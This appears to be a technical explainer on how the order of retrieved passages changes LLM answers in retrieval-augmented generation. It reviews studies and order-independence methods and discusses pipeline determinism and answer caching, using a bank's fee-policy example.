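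In this experiment, Llama 3 8B did worst when the answer was in the fourth or fifth passage, where the models Liu and colleagues tested had often done well. One reason may be that the Stable-RAG prompt puts the question before the passages, whereas it usually comes after them. Qwen3 models also did worse as the answer moved from early to late positions, and the smaller ones were more sensitive to its position.

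### Where in the model do the orders part ways?

Stable-RAG ran each question with its five passages in all 120 possible orders. For each order, it recorded the model's hidden state, the vector the model has computed, at the last token before the answer, after every layer. This gives 120 points per layer, one for each order. In the example it plots for Llama 3 8B, points that lead to different answers are mixed together in the early layers. In later layers, they separate into groups by answer.

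They also measured this on 10,000 questions. An algorithm sorted the 120 points into groups by similarity, and the researchers checked how well the answer from the point nearest each group's centre predicted the answers from the rest of the group. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score for Llama 3 8B rose from 69.3 after layer 8 to 81.3 after layer 16 and 83.9 after layer 32, the last. The score for Qwen3-8B rose from 77.9 after layer 8 to 79.6 after layer 16 and 87.6 after layer 36.

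The hidden states for different answers separate long before the last layer, around the middle in Llama and somewhat later in Qwen. This is more informative than separation at the last layer, where some is unavoidable because the model computes the first token of its answer from that layer's hidden state. The scores are also high from the start because a question with the same answer in all 120 orders gets a perfect score however the algorithm groups the points.

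By the middle layers, the model's internal state often already reflects one answer or the other. A reordering therefore does more than a rounding error, which typically tips a near-tie between two words at the end. The experiment doesn't show what causes the split. *Stable-RAG* attributes it to "structural instability" in the model's reasoning, but that describes the pattern more than it explains it.

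### With real retrieval, the average hardly moves

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that passage order had almost no effect on accuracy under realistic conditions. They first confirmed that order does have an effect in a controlled test, in which they gave Qwen 2.5 7B one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones and varied the position of the relevant one.

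They sorted irrelevant passages by how distracting they were. To measure this, they showed a model the question with only that passage, and told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

```
distracting effect = 1 − p(model declines | question, passage)
```

A passage scoring above 0.8 is a hard distractor, and one scoring below 0.2 is a weak distractor. In the bank's collection, a passage about the deadline for reclaiming an overdraft fee could be a hard distractor for a question about late fees. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over three question sets.

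| Irrelevant passages | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak distractors | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| One hard distractor in 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| One hard distractor in 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

In the first row, accuracy forms a shallow U as the relevant passage moves through the list, with 3.7 points between the best and worst positions. Hard distractors follow the same pattern, misleading the model in 36–44% of cases at the beginning or end of the list and 28–34% in the middle. A single hard distractor lowered accuracy by about six points on average, more than the 3.7-point effect of moving the relevant passage.

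In the realistic test, the researchers used the passages a retriever returned for a new set of 1,500 questions. They compared the retriever's order, the reverse order and a random one. These are the results for the top five passages from their best pipeline, which combined an embedding model with a reranker.

| Model | Retriever's order | Reversed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
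| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 |

None of the differences from the random order was statistically significant. Arranging the passages by the positions each model favored in the controlled test did no better.

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to what retrievers rank highest. A hard distractor resembles the question almost as much as the right passage does, so a good retriever ranks both highly. For over 60% of the questions, the embedding-based pipelines returned at least one hard distractor in the top ten. Moving the top-ranked passages into favoured positions therefore tends to help the relevant passages and the distractors alike, and the two effects cancel.

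This explanation fits the controlled results, but the realistic test doesn't isolate it, and a simpler explanation may account for much of the result. The controlled effect was only a few points, and it applied to lists with exactly one relevant passage. A real list often contains either several relevant passages, in which case one is usually well placed in any order, or none, in which case no order helps.

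### Equal averages, different answers

The two results don't contradict each other, because accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as with prefix caching and reworded questions. Suppose a bank tests 100 questions with the passages in order A and again in order B.

| | Right in order B | Wrong in order B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in order A** | 55 | 15 |
| **Wrong in order A** | 15 | 15 |

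Accuracy is 70% in both orders, yet 30 answers change between right and wrong.

If a model has the same accuracy, a, with the passages in either of two orders, the share of its answers that change between right and wrong from one order to the other can be anything from 0 to twice the smaller of a and 1 − a. At 70% accuracy, that range is 0 to 60%. Equal average accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of consistency. Li and colleagues define a model that ignores order as one whose average performance is about the same in every order, so a model could meet their definition and still change many of its answers.

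Cuconasu and colleagues didn't publish the number of answers that changed, but their significance test gives a rough idea of the minimum. With Qwen, the random order beat the retriever's order by 2.47 points, or 37 questions out of 1,500. A paired test compares this net gain with the number of questions that changed at all. For answers marked simply right or wrong, it comes to approximately

```
z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost)
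```

and a difference is significant at the usual level if z is above 1.96. With a net gain of 37, z stays below 1.96 only if at least 350 or so questions changed between right and wrong, almost a quarter of the total. If the researchers tested each of the three question sets separately, the minimum is about 120 questions, or 8%. Some of those changes could come from the judge model that marked the answers, but probably not most of them.

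The Stable-RAG researchers' own test of shuffled passages also shows small average losses. They tested seven versions of Llama 3 8B, all retrained or modified to cope better with retrieved text, on three question sets. Accuracy was 0.3 to 5.7 points lower with the passages in random order than in the retriever's order. The test did not include the unmodified model. *ReFilter* (2026), which proposes another such modification, reports that standard RAG lost more accuracy from shuffling than its own system did.

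*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) gives direct evidence that answers can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The study tested models that score passages by presenting the passages in ten random orders and counting how often the final answers disagreed between pairs of orders. Training the scoring model to depend less on order reduced the disagreement on all three question-answering collections, while accuracy stayed level.

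### How often do leading models change their answer?

The most recent large test of individual answers is *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026). They gave 18 models that providers offered in May 2026 the same evidence in six different orders, and counted a flip if the six answers were not all the same. One test reordered three to six short passages per question, and another reordered two to six whole documents per question.

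| Model | Passages reordered | Documents reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 20% | 13% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 33% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 40% | 27% |
| Average of all 18 models | 41% | 26% |

Every model changed some of its answers when the passages were reordered, but the stronger models did so much less often. The smallest, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, changed its answer on 72% of questions.

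These rates overstate the chance that two customers get different answers. A question counts as a flip even when five of the six orders give the same answer, though two randomly chosen orders would then give different answers only a third of the time. The researchers also compared the short answers as text, after some clean-up, so two phrasings of the same fact could count as different.

Some answers would have changed without any reordering. Paruchuri and colleagues sent the two Gemini models the same questions in the same order six times at temperature zero. On a set of difficult medical questions, Gemini-Pro gave more than one answer to 11% of them, compared with 20% when the order varied. For Gemini-Flash, the figures were 15% and 21%. Reordering therefore added 9 points for Pro and 6 for Flash, and most of the variation in Flash's answers occurred without it. There is no such check for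 the Claude and ChatGPT models, and their rates include the effect of random token choice because their providers did not accept a temperature setting.

More reasoning reduced flips but did not eliminate them. In another test on the medical questions, Gemini-Pro's flip rate fell from 41% to 28% as the researchers raised its reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens. Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are nearly immune to position bias. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues measured average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers flip.

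### When the passages contradict each other

Order matters most when two passages support different answers. Suppose the bank has cut the time everyone has to reclaim a late fee from 60 days to 30, but the old document is still in the collection. Both versions match the question almost equally well, so both reach the prompt, and a tiny difference in score determines which comes first.

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested this situation with 920 yes/no health questions. Each came with two web pages, one supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. Six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters answered each question twice, with the pages in opposite orders. The researchers took whichever of "yes" and "no" had the higher logit as the answer, so random token choice could not affect the result.

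| Model | Correct page first | Correct page second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Meditron3 8B | 78.5% | 71.3% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.1% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.6% | 81.5% |
| Average | 82.5% | 71.4% |

Without any pages, the models averaged 82.4% accuracy. Adding both pages did not improve accuracy when the correct one came first, and lowered it by 11 percentage points when the correct one came second. Swapping the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model.

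A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between the two orders, but the lowest rate of changed answers for any model was 11.4%, so at least that share of its answers changed. On a yes/no question, a changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At least 6.7% of its answers must therefore have become wrong when the correct page moved to second place, and at least 4.6% must have become right.

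All six models did better with the correct page first, but other experiments don't support a general rule that models favor the first passage. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) agrees with Han and colleagues that early passages have more influence when the evidence conflicts. But in *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models that had to follow the more recent of two sources generally did better when that source came later in the prompt, though *Gemma* models were right about equally often in both orders.

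The same passage order can make one model more accurate and another less accurate on the same task. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models contradictory claims from a reliable source and an unreliable one, such as Encyclopaedia Britannica and Reddit. With Britannica first, Llama 3.3 70B was 9 to 24 points more accurate and GPT-4o was 7 to 22 points less accurate (95% confidence intervals). The reasoning model o3-mini showed no clear difference. All three models made mistakes in both orders.

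A bank therefore can't protect itself by always putting the newer document first, unless it has checked that its model favours that position. For the 60-day rule, it would do better to delete the old document, because that removes the wrong answer from the prompt.

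## Can the answer be made independent of passage order?

Sorting the retrieved passages into a fixed order before adding them to the prompt stops retrieval order from changing the answer. Two searches that return the same passages for the same question then produce the same prompt, and a deterministic server gives the same answer. Some researchers have altered the model itself so that every order gives the same result, but this costs more and usually requires access to the model's internals.

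### Sorting by a fixed rule

Khatchadourian and Franco built a sort into the retriever for their tests on bank filings. It orders passages by four keys, and each key matters only if all the earlier ones tie:

1. the similarity score, highest first;
2. the priority of the filing section that the passage comes from;
3. the snippet's identifier;
4. the chunk's index number.

The last two keys settle any tie, so the same scores always give the same order. But the first key is still sensitive to tiny changes in the scores. If the bank retrieves four passages, such a change can switch their order in the prompt from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 1, 2, 4, 3.

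Khatchadourian and Franco write that their ordering puts the disclosure rules for US company filings ahead of similarity scores alone. But it sorts by score first, so section priority matters only when two passages have exactly the same score, which almost never happens with different passages.

Sorting the retrieved passages by identifier alone prevents score changes from reordering them. The retriever still uses scores to choose the four passages, but the program then writes them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Rounding the scores before sorting is not a substitute, because a small shift can still move a score across a rounding boundary. At two decimal places, 0.7451 becomes 0.75 and 0.7449 becomes 0.74, so a shift of 0.0002 can still reorder the prompt.

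The identifiers have to be permanent. If the index numbers passages as several threads insert them, a rebuild can renumber them all. A better identifier combines the document's name with the passage's position in it. Sorting by it also keeps each document's passages in reading order, so an exception such as "60 days instead of 30" always follows the rule it modifies.

Replacing the retriever's order with a fixed one probably reduces accuracy only slightly on average, since Cuconasu and colleagues found no significant difference between the retriever's order and a random one. But a fixed order can be bad for a particular question. For example, if the model overlooks the Premier exception when it comes third, and the fixed order puts it third, the model will overlook it every time.

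Neither sorting by score nor sorting by identifier helps when one passage replaces another, because the sets 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4 give different prompts in any order. Sorting by identifier can even change more of the model's vectors. Sorting by score usually puts a passage that barely made the list last, which leaves the vectors for the earlier passages unchanged. Sorting by identifier can put the same passage first, which changes the vectors for everything after it.

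### Set-Based Prompting

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduces Set-Based Prompting, which changes how an existing model processes the prompt without retraining it. The method alters both things that make a transformer depend on input order.

The method starts every passage at the same position number. Suppose the instructions take up positions 1 to 50 and the bank's three passages have 18, 14 and 12 tokens. Passage 1 then occupies positions 51 to 68, passage 2 positions 51 to 64 and passage 3 positions 51 to 62. The question starts at 69, after the longest passage. The method also blocks attention between passages, so a token in passage 3 can attend to the instructions and earlier tokens in passage 3, but not to passages 1 and 2.

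To prove that order no longer matters, they look at what attention computes for one token, i:

```
new vector for i = sum, over every token j that i can see, of
                   weight(i, j) × content(j)
```

The weight and the content depend on the tokens' vectors and position numbers. There are three cases.

- If token i comes before the passages, it can't see any of them, so their order can't affect it.
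- If token i is inside a passage, it sees the instructions and its own passage. Those tokens and their position numbers are the same wherever the passage stands in the prompt.
- If token i comes after the passages, in the question or the answer, it sees all of them. Reordering the passages changes neither the tokens nor their position numbers, only the order in which the terms enter the sum, and a sum is the same in any order.

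The rest of the network processes each token separately. If the vectors entering a layer don't depend on passage order, the vectors leaving it don't either, and the same holds for every later layer up to the logits.

The guarantee covers only the parts of the prompt that the method treats as an unordered set. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that numbering the items makes their order matter again, because the numbers become part of the text. Many RAG prompts number passages for citations ("Document 1", "Document 2"). A bank using this method would instead have to label each passage with something permanent, such as the name of the policy.

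### The cost in accuracy

McIlroy-Young and colleagues mainly tested Set-Based Prompting on multiple-choice questions, treating the answer options as the set. They also ran each model without the method, with the options in normal and reverse order. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the score with Set-Based Prompting fell within the range of those two scores for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct.

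That is a lenient standard. The bottom of the range is the share of questions the model answers correctly in both orders, and the top is the share it answers correctly in at least one. In the earlier example of 100 bank questions, where accuracy was 70% in each order, the range would run from 55% to 85%. A method that scored 56% would fall within that range despite being 14 points less accurate than the model was in either order.

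A stricter comparison used all 24 orders of the answer options on MMLU, a large exam-style test. With Set-Based Prompting, Llama 2 models scored in or above the middle half of the 24 results, but Llama 3 scored about as low as it did with its worst order.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons for the losses. The model does less computation, tokens in one item lack information from the others, and the prompt is unlike the training data, in which no two tokens share a position number. They hoped training with such prompts would help but did not test this.

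They also ran a test closer to RAG, with ten documents of which one contained the answer. Dividing the documents into a few groups and keeping the normal order inside each group worked better than treating all ten as a set. However, it gives up most of the guarantee. With two groups of five, the order of the groups doesn't affect the answer, but each group still has 120 possible internal orders that can change it.

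### Set-LLM

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, do retrain the model. They turn an ordinary language model into one that ignores the order of a set in four steps:

1. Remove the position numbers.
2. Remove the causal mask from the prompt, so that each prompt token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.
3. Add new position numbers that restart for each member of the set.
4. Block attention between members of the same set.

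The first two steps remove all dependence on order, including word order, so the model can't distinguish "Premier customers have 60 days and others 30" from "Premier customers have 30 days and others 60". Step 3 restores word order within each passage, but the model can still mix up facts from different passages. Suppose the passages are "Premier accounts: 60 days" and "Standard accounts: 30 days", where 60 and 30 have the same position. If every token can attend to every other, swapping the two numbers leaves the same tokens at the same positions, and the model computes the same answer. Step 4 prevents this by tying each number to its own passage.

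ARC-Challenge is a set of science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, scored 32.1% after the first two steps, 51.3% after the third and 57.8% after the fourth. Further training on general instructions raised its accuracy to 65.0%.

The table compares Set-LLM with ordinary models that had the same training. The second column is accuracy averaged over all orders of the options, and the third is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every order. Set-LLM's accuracy is the same by both measures.

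| Model | Ordinary, average order | Ordinary, right in every order | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56.3% | 26.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5% | 64.3% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6% | 21.9% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2% | 53.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 64.5% | 84.1% |

Across these five models and four question sets, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of 20 cases, with almost the same running time at equal precision. So with training, a model can ignore order without losing accuracy, at least on multiple-choice questions. Egressy and Stühmer mention RAG as a possible use but did not test it. Retrieved passages often refer to one another, whereas answer options seldom do and are only a few words long.

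### When passages can't see each other

With attention between passages blocked, the vectors for passage 3 can't include the late-fee rule from passage 1, so the model has to connect the exception to the rule while it reads the question or writes the answer. This could make answers worse when a question needs several documents.

*Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Corallo and Papotti, 2026) provides some evidence. Corallo and Papotti gave Mistral-Nemo-13B the top 90 passages for each question and compared three ways of using them. The figures are the percentage of responses that contain the correct answer.

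| Question set | One ordinary prompt | Passages encoded separately, then merged | Corallo and Papotti's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64 | 27 | 66 |
| MuSiQue | 28 | 11 | 34 |
| QAMPARI | 74 | 7 | 71 |
| Natural Questions | 76 | 38 | 81 |

The first three sets require evidence from several documents. Encoding passages separately and merging the results hurt most on QAMPARI, but it also halved the score on Natural Questions, where a single document is usually enough. Losing the connections between passages therefore can't explain the whole drop. Part of it probably comes from giving the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

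Encoding passages separately does not make a model ignore their order. *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (2024) encodes them this way to save time, and fine-tunes the model on 20,000 questions with ten retrieved passages each, along with other data. But as *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) describes the method, each token keeps its position from the input text, so moving a passage from first to third place changes the position numbers of its tokens.

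Corallo and Papotti's own method never puts the passages in one prompt. It runs a separate copy of the generation for each passage, plus one with no passage. For every possible next token, each copy computes a score:

```
score = (1 + β) × logit with the passage
        − β × logit without any passage
        + 2.5 × ln(relevance of the passage)
```

Here β controls how much weight the passage gets relative to what the model would have written without it. The highest-scoring token across all copies becomes the next token in every copy. The copy with passage 1 might supply "30 days", and the copy with passage 3 could then supply the Premier exception, because its input now includes the start of the answer.

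This method should work as a remedy for order sensitivity, because the largest of several numbers is the same in any order, even in floating point. Corallo and Papotti don't present it as one. A shift in the relevance scores can still matter, since the method uses them. If a passage's relevance falls from 0.75 to 0.74, its tokens' scores fall by 0.034 points, which can change the answer only where two tokens are nearly tied. The drawback is the storage needed for precomputed results, which took up about 11 gigabytes for 1,222 short passages with Llama 3.1 8B.

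In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that their method, PINE, makes the answer independent of passage order while letting every passage attend to every other. PINE assigns position numbers separately for each passage it processes. When the model computes the vectors for passage 3, it treats that passage as the last and arranges the others by importance, with the most important one nearest. It measures importance with attention weights that leave position out, so the arrangement doesn't depend on the order in which the program supplied the passages.

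Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on questions with 10 or 20 documents. PINE was 1.2 points better than the ordinary model's average over positions with 10 documents and 2.0 points worse with 20. PINE took about eight times as long with 20 documents, though they had not optimised their code.

They also compared PINE with an earlier method that, like Set-Based Prompting, blocks attention between passages and gives them the same position numbers. The task was to pick the better of two answers to a reasoning problem. Llama 3 8B scored 65.3% without either method, 56.5% with the blocking method and 73.4% with PINE. Blocking would probably reduce accuracy less in a typical RAG prompt, because this task depends on reading one answer in light of the other.

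### Does the proof survive rounding?

The proofs for Set-Based Prompting, Set-LLM and PINE all assume exact addition. In floating point, reordering the passages changes the order in which terms are added, which can change the rounding. A model that is independent of passage order in theory can therefore still produce different bits when the passages are reordered.

Egressy and Stühmer trained Set-LLM in bfloat16 but ran all their tests in float32, which they call crucial for keeping the answers the same in practice. At lower precision, small differences from the changed order of operations add up from layer to layer. They observed no inconsistencies in float32, but they checked only the answers to four sets of multiple-choice questions with at most five options each, which is weak evidence about long free-text answers. They don't report how often answers changed in bfloat16.

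There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of that rate. If reordering disturbs the logits about as much as batching does, the flip rates that Chu and colleagues measured in bfloat16 would be a reasonable first guess. Short answers would usually stay the same, but long ones would often change. Float32 would make flips rare but slow the server considerably.

Rounding could cause larger errors in PINE because it sorts passages by computed importance. If two passages are almost equally important, a rounding error could swap them, which would shift their position numbers by the length of a whole passage.

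Sorting the passages by identifier avoids all of this, because the server then adds the terms in the same order each time and, if it is deterministic, returns the same bits. If the bank sorts, it doesn't need a modified model for repeatability, but the modification has a different benefit when one passage replaces another. With Set-Based Prompting, the vectors for the remaining passages stay the same apart from rounding, because they never depended on the replaced passage. The change affects only the question and the answer. Nobody has tested whether this makes answers steadier when the retriever's list changes.

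### Training the model to care less

Zhang and colleagues developed Stable-RAG after measuring how often passage order leads to wrong answers. It trains the model on examples where its own answers disagree and leaves the architecture unchanged.

For each training question, the method takes the last layer's hidden states for all 120 passage orders used in the earlier experiment. It computes how similar each pair of states is, treats the similarities as links in a network, and splits the network into groups at the weak links. This technique, called spectral clustering, sets the number of groups from the data, with a minimum of two. The model then writes out one answer per group, from the state nearest the group's centre. The team estimates that this cuts the labelling work to about a third of what all 120 answers would need. Training on all 120 instead raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy only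 from 52.3% to 52.9%.

The answers become pairs, one to prefer and one to reject:

| The model's answers across orders | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right in some orders, wrong in others | Most frequent right answer | Most frequent wrong answer |
| Always wrong, and the passages lack the answer | "I don't know" | Most frequent wrong answer |
| Always wrong, but the passages contain the answer | The correct answer | "I don't know" |

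Training leaves out questions that the model always answers correctly. A standard technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the bank's model told a Premier customer "60 days" for 80 passage orders and "30 days" for 40, training would push it towards "60 days".

After training, the rate at which reordering led Llama 3 8B to a wrong answer fell from 50.8% to 28.3% when the answer was in the first passage, but only from 84.4% to 73.0% when it was in the last. The gap between the best and worst positions grew from 34.7 to 44.7 points. By the same reasoning as before, if each position used the same 1,000 questions, the order still determines whether the trained model is right on at least 44.7% of them. Because this is a minimum, the true share may still have fallen with training.

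Part of the improvement also comes from higher accuracy, since the rate counts wrong answers. Compared with ordinary DPO, which does not compare passage orders, Stable-RAG was 1.1 to 4.0 points more accurate in five of six tests and 0.95 points less accurate in the sixth. Another training method, Pos2Distill, which teaches the model to use unfavourable positions as well as favourable ones, reached 29.5% with the answer first and 73.2% with it last, almost the same as Stable-RAG.

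*ReFilter* is nearly independent of passage order by design. Instead of putting passages in the prompt, it uses a small encoder to turn each one into token vectors. A learned gate gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 according to its relevance, and the model adds the weighted sum to its own hidden state. The encoder handles each passage separately, so order affects the sum only because *ReFilter* also multiplies each token's weight by a learned number for its place in the combined list. This lets higher-ranked passages count for more, but moving a passage changes the numbers, so shuffling can lower accuracy. Making the numbers depend only on a token's place within its own passage would remove the effect of order, apart from rounding errors.

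### Voting over several orders

A bank can also ask the model the same question with the passages in several orders and take the most common answer. If it uses every possible order, the starting order makes no difference, because the set of orders is always the same. Egressy and Stühmer compared this kind of vote with Set-LLM on the ARC questions. With four options there are 24 orders, and the vote took 8,621 seconds with Gemma 2B, compared with 365 for Set-LLM. The vote raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 56.3% to 60.2%, while Set-LLM reached 65.0%.

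Five passages already need 120 runs, and the number grows too fast for most RAG systems. The vote also needs a fixed rule for ties. Egressy and Stühmer broke ties at random, so two votes on the same question could still end differently. If the answers are free text, the system also has to decide which of them mean the same thing before it can count them.

Rotating the list takes less computation, since k passages need only k runs, but the vote can still depend on the starting order. The rotations of 1, 2, 3 are 123, 231 and 312, while those of 1, 3, 2 are 132, 321 and 213, so the two votes have no prompt in common.

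The table lists which methods guarantee the same answer for the same set of passages when the question and everything else stay fixed. "In exact arithmetic" means that rounding can break the guarantee.

| Method | Independent of order? | Possible with a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by score | No, if scores shift | Yes |
| Sorting by identifier | Yes | Yes |
| Set-Based Prompting | Proved, in exact arithmetic | No |
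| Set-LLM | Proved, in exact arithmetic | No |
| PINE | Proved, in exact arithmetic | No |
| Vote over every order, fixed rule for ties | Yes | Yes |
| Vote over rotations | No, only less sensitive | Yes |
| Stable-RAG | No, only less sensitive | No |
| *ReFilter* | No, only less sensitive | No |

With a hosted model, the provider's server can still return different answers to an identical prompt, so sorting and voting remove only the variation caused by passage order.

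Sorting and voting can be combined. If the bank sorts three passages by identifier and then rotates the sorted list, it always sends the same three prompts, and on a deterministic server the vote always has the same result. The bank has to generate three answers instead of one, but the Premier customer's answer no longer depends on a single, possibly unlucky, order.

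## What must be fixed for a whole system to guarantee the same answer?

Sorting fixes the order of the passages, but a change at any other stage can still change the answer. To guarantee that the same question always gets the same answer, the bank has to fix the inputs of every stage. The table lists these inputs in pipeline order. The last two columns show who controls each input if the bank runs an open model on its own servers, and if it rents the generator from a provider.

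| What must stay the same | How to fix it | Own model | Rented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and their division into passages | Freeze a numbered copy | Bank | Bank |
| Index | Build it once and copy the file to every server | Bank | Bank |
| Embedding model and number format | Keep the weights and run them deterministically, or store each question's embedding | Bank | Bank, or the provider if the bank rents embeddings too |
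| Search | Exact search, or fixed settings on a fixed index, with a rule for ties | Bank | Bank |
| Passage order and prompt template | Sort by identifier and number each version of the template | Bank | Bank |
| Generator weights | Keep the file | Bank | Provider |
| Model server | Deterministic mode on the same hardware and software | Bank | Provider |
| Sampler state | Greedy decoding or a recorded seed | Bank | Provider, for many of the strongest models |
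| Surrounding program | Fixed rules for retries, time limits and filters | Bank | Bank and provider |

These conditions are sufficient because each stage gives the next one the same input. The same question gives the same embedding, which retrieves the same passages from the same index. These passages produce the same prompt, so the server computes the same logits and the sampler picks the same first token. Each later token depends only on the text before it, so the rest of the answer is the same.

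The prompt template can break the guarantee without anyone noticing. If it inserts today's date, every prompt changes at midnight. If it inserts the customer's name, customers with different names send different prompts for the same question.

The program around the model can also change the answer. Hydari and Iqbal list retries, time limits and fallback paths among the sources of variation. Suppose the bank's program waits ten seconds for the main model and then sends the question to a smaller one. On a busy day, some customers would get the smaller model's answer even though everything in the first eight rows of the table is fixed. Returning an error message instead would be less convenient but would keep the guarantee.

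The bank has to keep the weights file because it can't count on recreating it. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that developers should make AI systems rebuildable bit for bit from declared inputs, including the training code and data, the random numbers drawn during training, the software and the hardware. Hatta finds that even the most complete open release doesn't ensure that someone who repeats the training gets the same weights.

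If the bank rents its language model, it can guarantee only that the provider receives the same prompt every time, and even that requires the bank to run its own embedding model.

### When a provider retires a model

Hatta points out that the vendor of a remote model can change it or withdraw the service. After a shutdown, no setting can reproduce the old model's answers. Before then, the bank can send a few hundred questions from its logs to both the old model and its replacement, and have staff read the pairs of answers that differ in substance.

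If the bank rents its embedding model and the provider retires it, the bank has to embed the whole collection again. Good embedding models are small enough to run on modest hardware, so the bank can avoid this by running its own, even if it rents its generator.

### How small failures combine

Suppose a bank has fixed most of the table, but not all of it. It sends each question twice and finds that the retriever returns the same passages 98% of the time. When the passages are the same, they come in the same order 99% of the time, and when the order is also the same, the generator writes the same text 95% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that all three stages agree is

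0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92

Each rate is measured only on cases in which the earlier stages agreed, so multiplying the rates doesn't assume that the stages are independent. The product slightly understates the chance of identical text, because two different prompts can occasionally produce the same answer.

Money is better spent on the server than on retrieval, because a fully deterministic server would raise the total to 0.97, while perfect retrieval would raise it only to 0.94. The chance of full consistency also falls quickly as the number of questions grows. If a customer asks ten unrelated questions and then asks all ten again, the chance that all ten answers match the first set is 0.92^10, or about 44%.

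### Storing the answer

The bank can avoid most of this work by generating an answer once, storing it, and returning the stored copy whenever the same question comes in. The copies stay identical regardless of what happens to the server or the provider. This is the only method that still works after a provider retires a model.

The guarantee lasts only as long as the saved copy. Caches usually delete old or rarely used entries to save space, and the next customer then gets a newly generated answer. Two customers who ask before a copy exists can also get different answers, unless the program makes the second wait for the first one's answer. If the bank has several servers, they need to share one cache. The program also has to look up the answer by everything it depends on, including the type of account, or a Premier customer will get the copy meant for everyone else.

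A stored answer goes stale when the documents change. If the bank cuts a deadline from 60 days to 30, the cache keeps returning 60. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, a 2026 paper on systems that answer from web pages, measures staleness as the share of returned stored answers whose source page has changed since the program stored them. It detects changes by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a page's content. This overcounts, because even a corrected typo changes the hash. The simplest remedy is to give each stored answer a lifetime. The paper compares several rules for setting it, including a shorter lifetime for pages from sites that change often and half the usual lifetime for questions that contain a word about time.

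The bank knows when its own documents change, so it doesn't have to guess when stored answers are out of date. It could delete only the answers that used a changed passage, but this would miss answers affected by new documents. If the bank publishes a separate notice that extends the deadline for students, no existing passage changes, yet the stored answer is now incomplete. It is safer to store every answer under the version number of the whole collection, so that each new version starts with an empty cache.

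### Matching questions by meaning

An exact cache doesn't help when customers word the same question differently. A semantic cache embeds each new question, compares it with the stored ones, and returns the stored answer to the nearest question if the similarity is above a threshold.

Two questions can be very similar and still need different answers. Suppose the cache holds "30 days" as the answer to "How long do I have to reclaim a late fee?" and a customer asks, "How long do I have to reclaim a late fee on my Premier account?" The two questions probably have similar embeddings, but the right answer to the second is 60 days. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that an added condition can change the correct answer while barely changing the embedding. It also cites evidence that the similarity scores of right and wrong matches overlap, so no threshold separates them completely.

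*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested caches on an extreme case, requests that resembled one another but never repeated, so none should have received a stored response. An exact cache returned no stored responses, while GPTCache, a semantic cache, returned some, all of them wrong. The paper's own system, which stores small programs that build a response from the details of each request, answered over 97% of the simplest requests from its cache and got about 2% of those wrong.

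Other test results overstate the errors of semantic caches. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) examined matches that three public datasets label as wrong. People judged that 66 of 75 stored answers in one group could be reused unchanged, and the paper estimates that 81–88% of all the matches labelled wrong were acceptable. For example, two questions labelled as different both asked, in almost identical words, how a ban on certain rupee notes would affect the Indian economy. These findings are reassuring for a bank that worries about rephrased questions, but not for one that worries about questions that differ by one important condition.

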